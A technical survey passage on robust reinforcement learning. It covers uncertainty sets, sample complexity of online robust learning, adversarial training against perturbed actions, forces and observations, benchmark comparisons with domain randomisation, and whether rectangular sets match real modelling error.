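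An online learner starts with no data and must reach a state before it can try any actions there. Under a TV ball, this can make learning impossible, as in the earlier example where training never leaves Good. Contamination sets have the same problem, because they coincide with TV balls when the nominal transition is certain. Robust Q-learning avoids it by assuming that the training policy keeps visiting every state.

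He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, call this problem an "information deficit" and show that states training reaches very rarely can cause it, as well as entirely new ones. KL and chi-squared balls are therefore also affected.

Suppose an episode begins with $n$ fair coin tosses. Any tail takes the agent to Safe, where it stays, and $n$ heads take it to Bad. In Bad, it has one chance to return to Safe, using either of two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The agent earns 1 if it ends the episode in Safe. With a chi-squared radius of 1, the adversary can make every toss come up heads and lower the two success probabilities to 0.6 and 0. Choosing the worse action in Bad therefore lowers the robust value by 0.6. With 20 tosses, however, training reaches Bad only about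 once in a million episodes, and each extra toss doubles the expected number of episodes needed to reach it.

He and colleagues measure this difficulty with the "supremal visitation ratio". For each state, they divide how often the agent visits it under the worst kernel by how often the agent visits it under the nominal one, and they take the largest value over all states. The ratio is $2^n$ in the coin-toss example and infinite in the original example with Good and Bad. They prove that the number of episodes needed must grow with this ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio is unbounded.

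Earlier online methods for TV balls relied on a fail state or a similar condition, which fixes in advance where the adversary will send the agent. He and colleagues instead assume that the visitation ratio is finite. Their algorithm, ORBIT, estimates the nominal kernel from all the episodes so far and computes robust values by working backwards from the last step. It adds to each action's value a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action. The agent then follows the policy with the highest total, which favors actions it has tried less often. ORBIT works with TV, KL and chi-squared balls. In a small simulated problem, its policies became worse as the visitation ratio increased, which matches the theory.

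Ghosh, Atia and Wang claim in *ORVIT* that their algorithm needs neither a fail state nor a limit on the visitation ratio. It also uses bonuses, and it covers chi-squared and KL balls but not TV balls. For episodes of $H$ steps and a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, their bound is about $H^5(1+\rho)|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

The coin-toss example contradicts this bound. The number of states and the episode length both grow in proportion to $n$, so the bound grows only as a power of $n$. But no algorithm can learn which action is better in Bad without reaching it, and the expected number of episodes before the first visit is $2^n$, which exceeds any power of $n$ when $n$ is large enough. The chi-squared result must therefore need a further condition that limits how rarely training visits important states.

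Their bound for KL balls is consistent with the example only because it contains a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is already about 66 million for a three-step episode.

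## Training against perturbed actions, dynamics and observations

One way to prepare an agent for states it would not otherwise reach in training is to have an adversary disturb it as it learns. Many robust methods that use neural networks work this way because their problems have too many states for an exact worst-case calculation. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by whether they affect the agent's actions, the environment's dynamics or the agent's observations. An adversary that changes actions or dynamics is in effect choosing a transition kernel from a set, but one that changes observations is not.

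### Replaced actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study an agent whose chosen action is replaced, with probability $\alpha$, by one that an adversary chooses, much as a sudden push might interrupt a robot.

Write $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$ for the nominal value of action $a$. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$, the expected value is $(1-\alpha)Q(s,a) + \alpha Q(s,b)$. The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second, so neither needs to know what the other will do. The backup is

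$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b).$$

It follows that some deterministic policy is optimal, and that it makes no difference who commits first.

To find the uncertainty set behind this backup, suppose that rewards depend only on the state. If the adversary chooses action $b$ with probability $\pi'(b \mid s)$, the next state after the agent chooses $a$ has the distribution

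$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \alpha D_s, \qquad D_s = \sum_b \pi'(b \mid s)\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,b).$$

This is a contamination set with $R=\alpha$, except that $D_s$ must be a mixture of the distributions that actions in $s$ can produce, whereas the ordinary set allows any distribution. (The adversary picks one $D_s$ for the whole state, so the set is s-rectangular. Letting it pick separately for each action would give the same backup, because the same replacement is worst for all of them.)

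When rewards depend on the action, replacing the action also changes the reward. Tessler and colleagues write the possible rewards and the possible kernels as two separate sets, but the equivalence holds only if a single replacement action determines both. Otherwise the adversary could combine the low reward of one action with the bad next state of another.

If A and B from the test decision are the only two actions in a state and $\alpha = 0.1$, the most harmful replacement is A, which is worth 8. Choosing B is then worth $0.9 \times 8.1 + 0.1 \times 8 = 8.09$ and choosing A is worth 8. The values under contamination were 7.29 and 7.2, because that adversary could send the agent directly to the state worth 0. Here the agent reaches that state only by chance after taking B. If the state had a third action that always led to the state worth 0, the values would again be 7.29 and 7.2, even though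 the agent would never choose that action.

The second term of the backup is the same for every action in a state but varies between states. It is low where one wrong action would do serious harm, so the agent learns to avoid such states. In the example of the walker at a fork, one wrong action leads over the edge on the cliff path but not on the inland path. With $\alpha=0.1$ the cliff path has a value of 8.55 and the inland path 9.03, so the walker goes inland, as it does whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.05. These values match those for Hwang and Hong's adjacent contamination set. The two models coincide when transitions are deterministic and rewards depend only on the state.

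In the servicing example, the worst replacement for servicing the machine is to skip a service, which lowers the machine's value only slightly if it happens occasionally. With $\alpha=0.1$, the machine is worth 11.69, compared with 12 under the nominal kernel. Servicing remains the best policy for every $\alpha$ below 1, whereas ordinary contamination makes the owner stop servicing at a radius of about 0.021.

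But the adversary can cause only what some action already causes in the model. The owner of the machine that had never broken down can keep it or sell it, and neither action leads to a breakdown under the nominal kernel. That owner keeps the machine for every $\alpha$ below 1, so this kind of robustness does not protect against the breakdown missing from the model.

The restriction makes learning easier because the learner can reach, by choosing actions, every state that the adversary can reach. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this in an algorithm called ARRLC, which plays an adversarial action with probability $\alpha$ during training. For episodes of $H$ steps and errors $\varepsilon$ below $H/|S|$, ARRLC needs about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as ordinary learning in the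 worst case. It needs no fail state and no limit on the visitation ratio. The paper's matching lower bound comes from the case $\alpha=0$, so learning might take less data when $\alpha$ is larger.

Liu and colleagues also relate the replacement model to a total-variation (TV) ball around the agent's action probabilities instead of the next-state probabilities. The TV adversary is stronger than the replacement adversary against a randomised policy, because it can take probability from the best action first, but the two are equally strong against a deterministic policy. Some deterministic policy is optimal in the replacement model, so that policy is also optimal against the TV adversary.

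### Blended actions

When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the adversary can instead blend its action $b$ with the agent's action $a$, so that the system carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. Tessler and colleagues call this the noisy action-robust model. The adversary's contribution resembles a constant interfering force, such as extra weight. Each choice of $b$ gives a different kernel, so the model also defines an s-rectangular uncertainty set, but the agent may now need to randomise.

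For example, a driver must steer around an obstacle straight ahead. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the reward is the size of the turn in either direction. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a driver who always steers fully right gets 0.8, because the adversary steers left. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between full left and full right gets 0.9 on average, because any push by the adversary that weakens one turn strengthens the other by the same amount.

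### Experiments with actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that false observations have been studied more often than disturbed actions. Gu and colleagues tested two standard deep learning methods, PPO and SAC, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the actions or the observations. Rewards fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when it appeared only after training. These results show that the standard methods are fragile, but they don't measure the worst case, because random noise is a weaker test than an adversary.

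In older experiments, Tessler and colleagues trained a neural-network agent and an adversary together on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, then removed the adversary and tested the agent after changing the robot's mass. The replacement model did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. With settings chosen on Hopper, both models beat the ordinary method on most of the other simulated robots. The replacement model did worse than the ordinary method at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

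Both models often did better even when nothing disturbed the robot, which suggests that part of the gain is largely unrelated to the worst case. When the agent collected its data without interference but still learned from the robust objective, the blended model kept most of its advantage, but the replacement model lost its own. The replacement model's advantage had therefore depended on the exploration that the adversary's unusual actions provided.

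### Forces and physical parameters

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train an agent against an opponent that applies forces to the robot. They reason that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, unexpected friction resembles a force on the foot against the direction of motion. The opponent sees the state and chooses a force, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between improving the agent against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed agent.

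Each permitted force gives a next-state distribution for every action. The opponent can choose a different force in every state, so these distributions form an s-rectangular set, and the largest permitted force acts as its radius. This set differs from a TV ball. Suppose the simulator is deterministic and a light push moves the robot's next position by one centimetre. The new position has probability 1 instead of 0, so the TV distance from the nominal distribution is 1, the maximum. No TV ball or contamination set with a radius below 1 contains the resulting kernel, because these sets limit how much probability can move, however short the distance.

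Other methods vary physical parameters such as mass and friction. A fixed but unknown mass affects the transitions from every state, so the resulting set of kernels is not rectangular. If the opponent can choose a new mass at every step, the set becomes rectangular but includes unrealistic dynamics in which a robot's mass jumps between steps.

The planner must also choose the range of forces or parameters. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding and that very large forces make learning unstable. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier methods for assuming that someone has already tuned this range, and tries to train a useful agent even when the adversary can select unrealistically hard conditions.

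### Comparisons with domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction, at random during training, without an opponent, and maximises the average reward. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to handle differences between simulation and reality. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to language models that use software tools, where the variations are noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools.

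A policy with a high average return can still do very badly in some environments. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 in 99 of 100 simulated environments and −100 in the other, while a second policy has a return of 8 in all of them. Domain randomisation favours the first because its average return is higher, at 8.9, whereas a robust method would select the second because its worst-case return is higher.

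Gu and colleagues provide more than 60 tasks for comparing robust methods. In their tests, the OMPO method lost much of its reward when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and foot changed length. On two robot-arm tasks, the RSC method gave steadier results than DBC and ATLA, which trains against a learned observation adversary. These disturbances were present in both training and testing, so the experiments measured how well each method learns in a changing system, but not how it responds to new disturbances.

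Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared domain randomisation directly with other training methods in *RRLS*, a set of six simulated robot tasks. They trained each method for five million steps on five of the tasks, with ten random seeds, and tested it over a grid of three physical parameters. The ordinary method, TD3, trained only on the standard parameters. M2TD3 extends TD3 by estimating an action's value for each set of parameters and training an opponent to pick the worst set.

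In the companion paper *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) limited how fast the opponent could change the parameters. They scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and let the opponent move by at most 0.001 per step, so crossing one parameter's whole range took at least 1,000 steps. They added this limit to RARL and M2TD3, and tested all the agents against new opponents with the same limit.

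The table gives average scores over the five tasks, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 in each task. With fixed parameters, the two papers report the same scores for the methods they share, so these results are not independent.

| Training method | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters | Slowly changing opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
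| Blended actions | −0.58 | −0.58 | not tested |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL with slow changes | 0.92 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| M2TD3 with slow changes | 1.02 | 2.91 | 2.90 |

Domain randomisation did better than RARL in all three columns, although it does not optimise for the worst case. For the worst fixed parameters, it scored higher on three tasks and RARL on two. The text of *RRLS* reverses this. The spread across seeds was larger than the gap between the two methods, so the ranking is uncertain. The agents trained with blended actions scored low partly because they trained against disturbed actions, while the test changed masses and friction.

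Training with slow changes helped both adversarial methods, which suggests that an opponent free to change the physics at every step makes agents too cautious. The paper concludes that agents trained this way outperformed domain randomisation against the slowly changing opponent. On average, both M2TD3 and RARL did so when the agent also saw either the current parameters or its previous state and action. Without that information, as in the table, only M2TD3 did, while RARL with slow changes scored 1.46 and domain randomisation 1.47. On Ant, a four-legged robot, slow changes made M2TD3 worse, with a score of −0.06 for the worst fixed parameters, compared with 1 for ordinary M2TD3.

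The scale divides each score by the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, which exaggerates differences on tasks where that gap is small and gives those tasks a large effect on the average. The test range also affects the results. Hopper's standard torso mass is 3.53, but the test covers only masses from 0.1 to 3, so TD3 was tested only on robots lighter than the one it had trained on.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes *RRLS* and *Robust Gymnasium* as still new, with few users. *RobustRLlib* (2026) has since added another shared library and benchmark.

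The original RARL results look better than these comparisons, but the baseline was weaker because it trained without any disturbance. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated robots. When they changed the mass or friction after training, the RARL policies generally kept more of their reward than the baseline policies. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy earned a reward of 5,854 on the two-legged Walker2d, and the best baseline policy earned 5,418. On Hopper the two were almost equal, at 3,590 for RARL and 3,614 for the baseline.

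### False observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, consider an adversary who changes only what the agent sees. For instance, a faulty GPS reading does not move a car but may make it turn into a wall. The adversary must choose the false observation from a set around the true state. In the paper's experiments, this set is an $L_\infty$ ball, so every sensor reading can be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The ball surrounds a state rather than a probability distribution, so it differs from the $L_\infty$ uncertainty sets discussed earlier.

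In a robust MDP the agent always knows its current state, and one policy is best from every starting state if the uncertainty set is compact, convex and s-rectangular. If an adversary can falsify observations, there may be no such policy. Suppose going left earns 1 in state X, going right earns 1 in state Y, the other moves earn 0, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. A policy that goes left when it sees X and right when it sees Y guarantees 0, because the adversary can swap the observations. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ whatever it sees guarantees $p$ in X and $1-p$ in Y. Raising one guarantee lowers the other, so no policy is best in both states, and no compact, convex, s-rectangular uncertainty set can reproduce the problem.

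When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false observations, and dynamic programming finds the worst case. Optimizing the policy is harder because every change to it also changes what each false observation can make the agent do.

Zhang and colleagues therefore limit how much the policy reacts to small changes in what it sees. If $\delta$ is the largest TV distance between the action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted false observation of it, they prove that the loss in value is at most

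$$2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) r_{\max}\,\delta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless $\delta$ is below about 0.005. But it does motivate a penalty on $\delta$ during training, which they add to PPO and call SA-PPO.

Ordinary agents remain vulnerable to false observations in more recent tests. Gu and colleagues gave a language model the task description, the current state and the reward, and asked it to produce false observations within a fixed range. A PPO agent controlling Ant lost more reward under these observations than under uniform random noise, and frequent attacks did more harm than occasional ones.

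The 2020 experiments compared SA-PPO with ordinary PPO and with PPO trained under attack in half of its steps. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, with no attack and under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Training method | Hopper: no attack / attack | Walker2d: no attack / attack | Humanoid: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
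| PPO with attacks in training | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| SA-PPO | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Simply adding attacks to training almost destroyed performance, even when the agent was tested without attacks. SA-PPO earned far more reward than ordinary PPO under attack, and also earned more when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times for each task, and most SA-PPO agents again withstood attacks better.

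A year later, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) returned to adversarial training with a stronger adversary. The best attack on a fixed policy is the solution of an MDP, so the method alternates between training a second agent to find that attack and training the first agent against it. Gu and colleagues later tested this method, called ATLA, on robot arms.

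### Why a trained opponent gives no certificate

The reward a policy earns against any particular opponent is only an upper bound on its robust value. A certificate requires a lower bound on the reward that holds against every permitted opponent.

Ordinary PPO on Walker2d earned a reward of 4,620 when undisturbed and 4,589 under an attack guided by the value estimates from training. Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack, with the same limit on the size of the false readings, reduced the reward to 914. Testing with only the first attack would have made the policy look robust.

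Another problem is that training the agent and the opponent together may never converge. Suppose the agent chooses $x$, the opponent chooses $y$, and the agent's reward is $xy$, which the opponent tries to minimize. The solution is $x=y=0$, but if the two take turns making small steps in the direction that helps them, they circle this point forever. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest control problems. With neural networks, training can also stop at a point where small changes help neither side but a larger change by the opponent would do much more damage. Some methods train against a population of opponents, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

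Testing a finished policy against a newly trained opponent is more reliable because the policy no longer changes while the opponent learns. The time-constrained experiments did this, training each new opponent for five million steps and checking that its performance had levelled off, although a stronger opponent could still exist.

For small problems, dynamic programming computes the robust value exactly when the kernel is known, and ARRLC gives upper and lower bounds that hold with high probability when it is not. For neural networks, certificates come from bounding the network's output over every permitted input. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes such methods from training defences that have only withstood particular attacks. In one test by Zhang and colleagues on the video game Pong, an agent trained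 with their penalty kept the maximum score of 21 under attack, while an ordinary agent fell from 21 to −21. Yet they could not certify that any of the robust agent's actions would stay the same under every permitted attack.

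## Whether the sets match real modelling error

A certificate or a robust value holds only for the kernels in the chosen set, so it is useful only if the real system's kernel is in that set. Each set shape reflects a different assumption about how the model could be wrong. A contamination set, for example, suits a system that usually follows the model but occasionally does something unrelated, like a robot with a loose cable. The right radius depends on whether the error comes from too little data or from a flaw in the model that more data would not reveal.

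### Radii from data

Suppose a planner has recorded $N$ independent transitions after one action, which has $n$ possible next states. The TV distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is the largest gap, over all groups of next states, between a group's frequency and its true probability. Leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, there are $2^n-2$ groups to check. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, one group's frequency exceeds its probability by $t$ or more with a chance of at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$. Adding these chances over all the groups and setting the total equal to $\delta$, the permitted chance of failure, gives the radius

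$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2^n-2}{\delta}}.$$

With 10 next states, 100 samples and 95% confidence, the TV radius is 0.22, or about 0.45 as an $L_1$ distance. This is cautious, since the TV error averages about 0.12 when all ten next states are equally likely.

Halving the radius takes four times as many samples. If the radius must hold for 10,000 state-action pairs at once, each pair gets a ten-thousandth of the permitted chance of failure, and the radius rises from 0.22 to 0.31. The number of next states matters more. With 1,000 of them, the formula gives a radius of 1.87 from 100 samples, which excludes no distribution because TV distance never exceeds 1. Bringing the radius back to 0.22 takes about 7,000 samples per pair.

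With $\gamma=0.95$, a radius of 0.22 shortens the effective horizon from 20 steps to about 4. In the servicing example, which has only two next states, the TV policy stops servicing the machine at any radius above 0.022. The formula gives a radius that small only after about 3,800 observations of each action.

For rare events, the formula gives a radius that is especially larger than necessary. It gives 0.14 for the owner whose machine has run for 100 periods without a breakdown. A direct calculation gives 0.03, because a machine with a breakdown probability of 0.03 survives 100 periods only about 5% of the time. The owner should sell at either radius, but keeping the machine would be justified after 444 periods without a breakdown under the direct calculation, compared with about 41,000 under the formula.

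For an $L_2$ ball, a similar argument gives a radius of 0.27 for 100 samples, regardless of the number of next states. This advantage is smaller than it appears, because the closed form multiplies the radius by the spread of values, which tends to grow with the number of states.

Contamination sets match sampling error poorly. If a next state with true probability 0.001 appears once in 100 samples, its estimated probability is 0.01. Every distribution in a contamination set gives each next state at least $1-R$ times its estimated probability, so the set contains the true distribution only if $R$ is at least 0.9.

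### The coverage guarantee

If the set contains the true kernel with 95% probability, then with at least that probability, every policy's expected reward is at least its robust value. This bound holds for all policies at once, so the optimizer's curse doesn't invalidate it when the planner uses the same data to build the set and choose the policy. The bound is on expected reward, so a single run can still earn less. A policy's expected reward may still be at least its robust value even if the true kernel lies outside the set.

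An uncertainty set that covers every policy gives a low guarantee for any particular one. Suppose ten next states have values 0, 1, ..., 9 and each appears 10 times in 100 samples, so the estimated average is 4.5. If these values were fixed in advance, an ordinary one-sided 95% confidence limit for the average would be about 4.03. The TV ball of radius 0.22 gives a lower limit of 2.64 because it must also cover every other way of assigning values to the states.

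The guarantee assumes that the recorded transitions are independent draws from the kernel the policy will run on. Records from another hospital, an earlier year or a simulator may not satisfy this assumption.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

Structural error is a mismatch between the process that produced the data and the one in which the policy will run. Suppose a simulator has no slipping, but the real robot slips on 10% of its steps. With ten possible next states, a million simulated transitions shrink the set's radius to 0.002, but the true distribution is 0.1 away, and more simulation would only shrink the set further around the wrong kernel.

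Estimates from records of the real system can be wrong in the same way if the records omit an important variable. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are frail. Frail patients recover with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.8, whichever of two drugs they take, so each drug has a true recovery rate of 0.6. Doctors give the stronger drug to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. If the records omit frailty, the estimated recovery rates will be about 0.48 for the stronger drug and 0.72 for the weaker one. Both estimates are off by 0.12 however many patients the clinic treats. After about 130 records of each drug, the 95% radius is smaller than this error.

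The planner cannot calculate the radius for structural error from the sample size, and has to compare the model with the real system or rely on judgement about what the model omits. It can help to work out the radius at which the decision changes, such as 0.022 for servicing, and judge whether the model could be wrong by that much, though the guarantee then depends on that judgement being right.

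### The case against rectangular sets

A rectangular set lets the estimates for all states be wrong in the worst direction at once. Critics object that independent errors are unlikely to all be large at the same time, and that errors with a common cause cannot vary independently of each other.

Kumar and colleagues make the argument about independent errors geometrically. A rectangular set resembles a cube, and most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its corners, where every error is large. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube around it. They prove that the smallest rectangular set containing an $L_2$ ball over the whole kernel has a larger volume than the ball, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states.

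Comparing volumes exaggerates the problem, because the planner cares about the loss of value. Suppose a policy's value depends equally on 100 estimates, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The total error exceeds 16 in the harmful direction only 5% of the time. A ball that contains all the errors with probability 95% allows a worst-case loss of 112. A cube with the same probability allows 347, about three times as much. The smallest cube around the ball allows 1,115, but it is much larger than a rectangular set needs to be for 95% coverage.

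*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* gives a statistical version of this argument. With plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets are ellipsoids around the maximum-likelihood estimate, which are not rectangular.

Rectangular sets can also be too conservative when errors in several transition probabilities have a common cause. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then slide a box across the floor, and each task succeeds with probability 0.9 in the model. Extra friction helps on the ramp and hinders the sliding, so the true probabilities are $0.9+x$ and $0.9-x$, for some $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The chance of completing both tasks is $0.81-x^2$, which is never below 0.80. A rectangular set allows friction to be low on the ramp and high on the floor, so the guaranteed chance is only $0.8\times0.8=0.64$.

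A common cause makes a rectangular set too pessimistic when the cause does harm in some states and good in others. But if extra friction helped with both tasks, low friction would hurt both, and the true worst case would also be 0.64. Frailty may be like this too, if a frail patient is less likely to recover from every state of health.

A rectangular set that contains all the plausible kernels still gives a valid lower bound, which dynamic programming can compute. But the resulting policy may be a poor choice, as for the vendor who could guarantee 0.25 while the rectangular value was 0. *Policy Gradient Algorithms* warns that such a policy may also perform badly on new data.

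When only one parameter is uncertain, such as friction, a planner can partly correct a guarantee that is too low by computing the policy's value at many levels of that parameter. The lowest result is the policy's actual guarantee, for example 0.80 instead of 0.64, although a different policy might guarantee more.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model common causes with a small number of factors. Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, and every state-action pair mixes the same factors with its own fixed weights $u_i(s,a)$. The adversary chooses each factor from a set $\mathcal W_i$, independently of the other factors. For example, one factor might describe a stable course of illness and another a declining one. If the probability of death in the declining factor rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the overall probability of death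 rises by 0.015 for a pair that gives that factor a weight of 0.3, and by 0.04 for a pair that gives it a weight of 0.8.

This links transitions in different states, but value iteration still works:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u_i(s,a)\min_{w\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')V(s')\Big\}.$$

Each round needs one minimisation per factor instead of one per state-action pair, and some deterministic policy is optimal. But the planner must know the weights exactly, because the set does not allow for errors in them. Goyal and Grand-Clément obtain both weights and factors by approximately factorising the nominal kernel.

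They tested the model on two small problems. One has ten states, in which a machine deteriorates or undergoes repair, and they fitted 12 factors to its 20 state-action pairs. The other has five health states, a death state and three drug doses. They compared the factor set with an s-rectangular set, and both sets let each probability change by at most $\tau$. The table scales rewards so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 under the nominal kernel. The last two rows average over 10,000 random kernels in which each probability differs from its nominal value by at most $\tau$.

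| | Machine, $\tau=0.05$ | Machine, $\tau=0.09$ | Health, $\tau=0.05$ | Health, $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, worst case in factor set | 94.40 | 90.04 | 50.26 | 35.63 |
| Ordinary policy, worst case in s-rectangular set | 91.74 | 85.46 | 45.75 | 31.51 |
| Factor policy, worst case in factor set | 94.40 | 90.04 | 50.26 | 36.56 |
| s-rectangular policy, worst case in s-rectangular set | 91.90 | 86.62 | 52.09 | 38.69 |
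| Factor policy, nominal kernel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.92 |
| s-rectangular policy, nominal kernel | 99.28 | 97.81 | 91.48 | 89.56 |
| Factor policy, random kernels | 98.46 | 97.55 | 82.08 | 73.77 |
| s-rectangular policy, random kernels | 97.73 | 95.79 | 74.52 | 64.94 |

Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that the factor set is less conservative. In the machine problem, however, the factor policy was identical to the ordinary policy. They first suggested that robustness might be unnecessary there, but in a later version of the paper they take the same result as a sign that the factor model responds to uncertainty only when necessary. Testing on the random kernels measures average performance, which favours policies close to the ordinary one.

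The health results also contradict the simple ranking, because the s-rectangular policy has the higher guarantee (52.09 compared with 50.26). No policy can guarantee more than 50.26 in the factor set, so that set must be harsher for the s-rectangular policy.

The two sets also had different budgets. The factor set limited the $L_1$ change for each action to $\tau\sqrt{|S|}$. The s-rectangular set limited the total change across all actions in a state to $\tau\sqrt{|S||A|}$, and against a deterministic policy the adversary could apply all of it to one action. That is 1.4 times the factor set's limit with two actions and 1.7 times with three.

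Grand-Clément and colleagues later proved that every policy has the same worst-case value under a factor set as under its sa-rectangular hull, the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. The result assumes that rewards do not depend on the next state, which is true of both problems. The differences in the table must therefore come from the sizes and shapes of the sets for individual states and actions, not from the links between states. Factor models can still reduce computation, and they may give a more realistic range for each transition.

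### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

In the same paper, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a convex, compact set is compatible with dynamic programming exactly when it is s-rectangular. Compatible means that repeated backups, with a separate minimisation in each state, give the exact worst-case value for every stationary policy, starting distribution, discount factor and reward function, including rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that depend on the next state. If the backup instead minimises separately for each state-action pair, the compatible sets are exactly the sa-rectangular ones.

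In this result, "tractable" means that the backup gives the right answer for every reward function, regardless of computing time. The backup can therefore still work with a linked set for one particular reward function, and other methods may solve problems with linked sets.

The proof requires a condition that Grand-Clément and colleagues call simultaneous solvability. The backup computes the worst probabilities in each state separately, so its result is exact only if a single kernel in the set is worst in every state at once. Rectangular sets always contain such a kernel, because the adversary can combine the worst choices from different states.

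Among convex sets, only rectangular ones make the backup exact for every choice of rewards. If one kernel's probabilities for the ramp and another's for the floor are both extreme points of what the set allows in those states, then, up to a technical limiting argument, some choice of rewards makes each the only worst case in its own state. For the backup to be exact with those rewards, the set must contain a kernel that combines the two. The same argument applies to every combination of extreme points, and convexity then implies that the set contains all other combinations. Without convexity, the backup can be exact even if the set isn't rectangular, because the set can lack combinations that are never the only worst case.

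This result does not apply to factor models because they assume that rewards do not depend on the next state. The adversary therefore minimizes the same average of $V(s')$ in every state, and the same choice of factors is worst everywhere. Suppose instead that rewards do depend on the next state. Two states share a single factor, which leads to X or Y. The first state gives a reward of 1 for reaching X, and the second gives a reward of 1 for reaching Y. The probability of X can be anything from 0 to 1, and the process starts in either state with equal probability and stops after one step. The expected reward is always 0.5, but separate worst-case backups give 0 for both states.

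Grand-Clément and colleagues also describe broader models in which both the weights and the factors can vary. These too have the same values as their rectangular hulls, because the backup always computes the hull's value. A linked set can therefore give a higher guarantee than its hull only where the backup is wrong, as with the ramp and the box. In those cases the planner needs another method.

### Limiting how many states deviate

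A planner can also limit the number of states whose probabilities differ from the nominal ones. Grand-Clément calls this a "lightning does not strike twice" set. Suppose a journey has ten stages, each with a success probability of 0.99, or 0.9 if that stage deviates from the model. The chance of finishing is 0.90 if no stage deviates, 0.35 if every stage does, and at least 0.75 if no more than two do.

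The worst case is easy to compute if the agent visits each state at most once and sees each deviation when it happens. The planner adds a counter of the remaining deviations to the state. At each stage the adversary either follows the nominal probabilities or uses the worst ones and lowers the counter by one. This uncertainty set is k-rectangular, meaning that the choices already made in some states leave at most $k$ possibilities for the others.

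The higher guarantee requires a policy that depends on how many deviations have already happened, and Grand-Clément and colleagues note that the method relies on a finite horizon. The planner must also justify the limit on deviations. If each of the ten stages deviates independently with probability 5%, more than two deviate only about 1% of the time. But a common cause such as friction could alter all ten at once, and the limit would then exclude the true dynamics.

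### Searching for the worst linked kernel

Grand-Clément and colleagues find that if dynamic programming can evaluate every fixed policy, it can also find the best stationary one. They infer that the main difficulty in robust planning is finding the worst kernel, so methods for general linked sets concentrate on that step.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms* describes the kernel with a few parameters, such as friction, and searches for the values that make a given policy perform worst. The transition probabilities must be linear in the parameters, plus a constant. The search can miss the worst case if it only moves in the direction that lowers performance. For the robot with the ramp and the box, both extremes of friction are local minima of performance, and in a less symmetrical problem the search could stop at the less harmful one.

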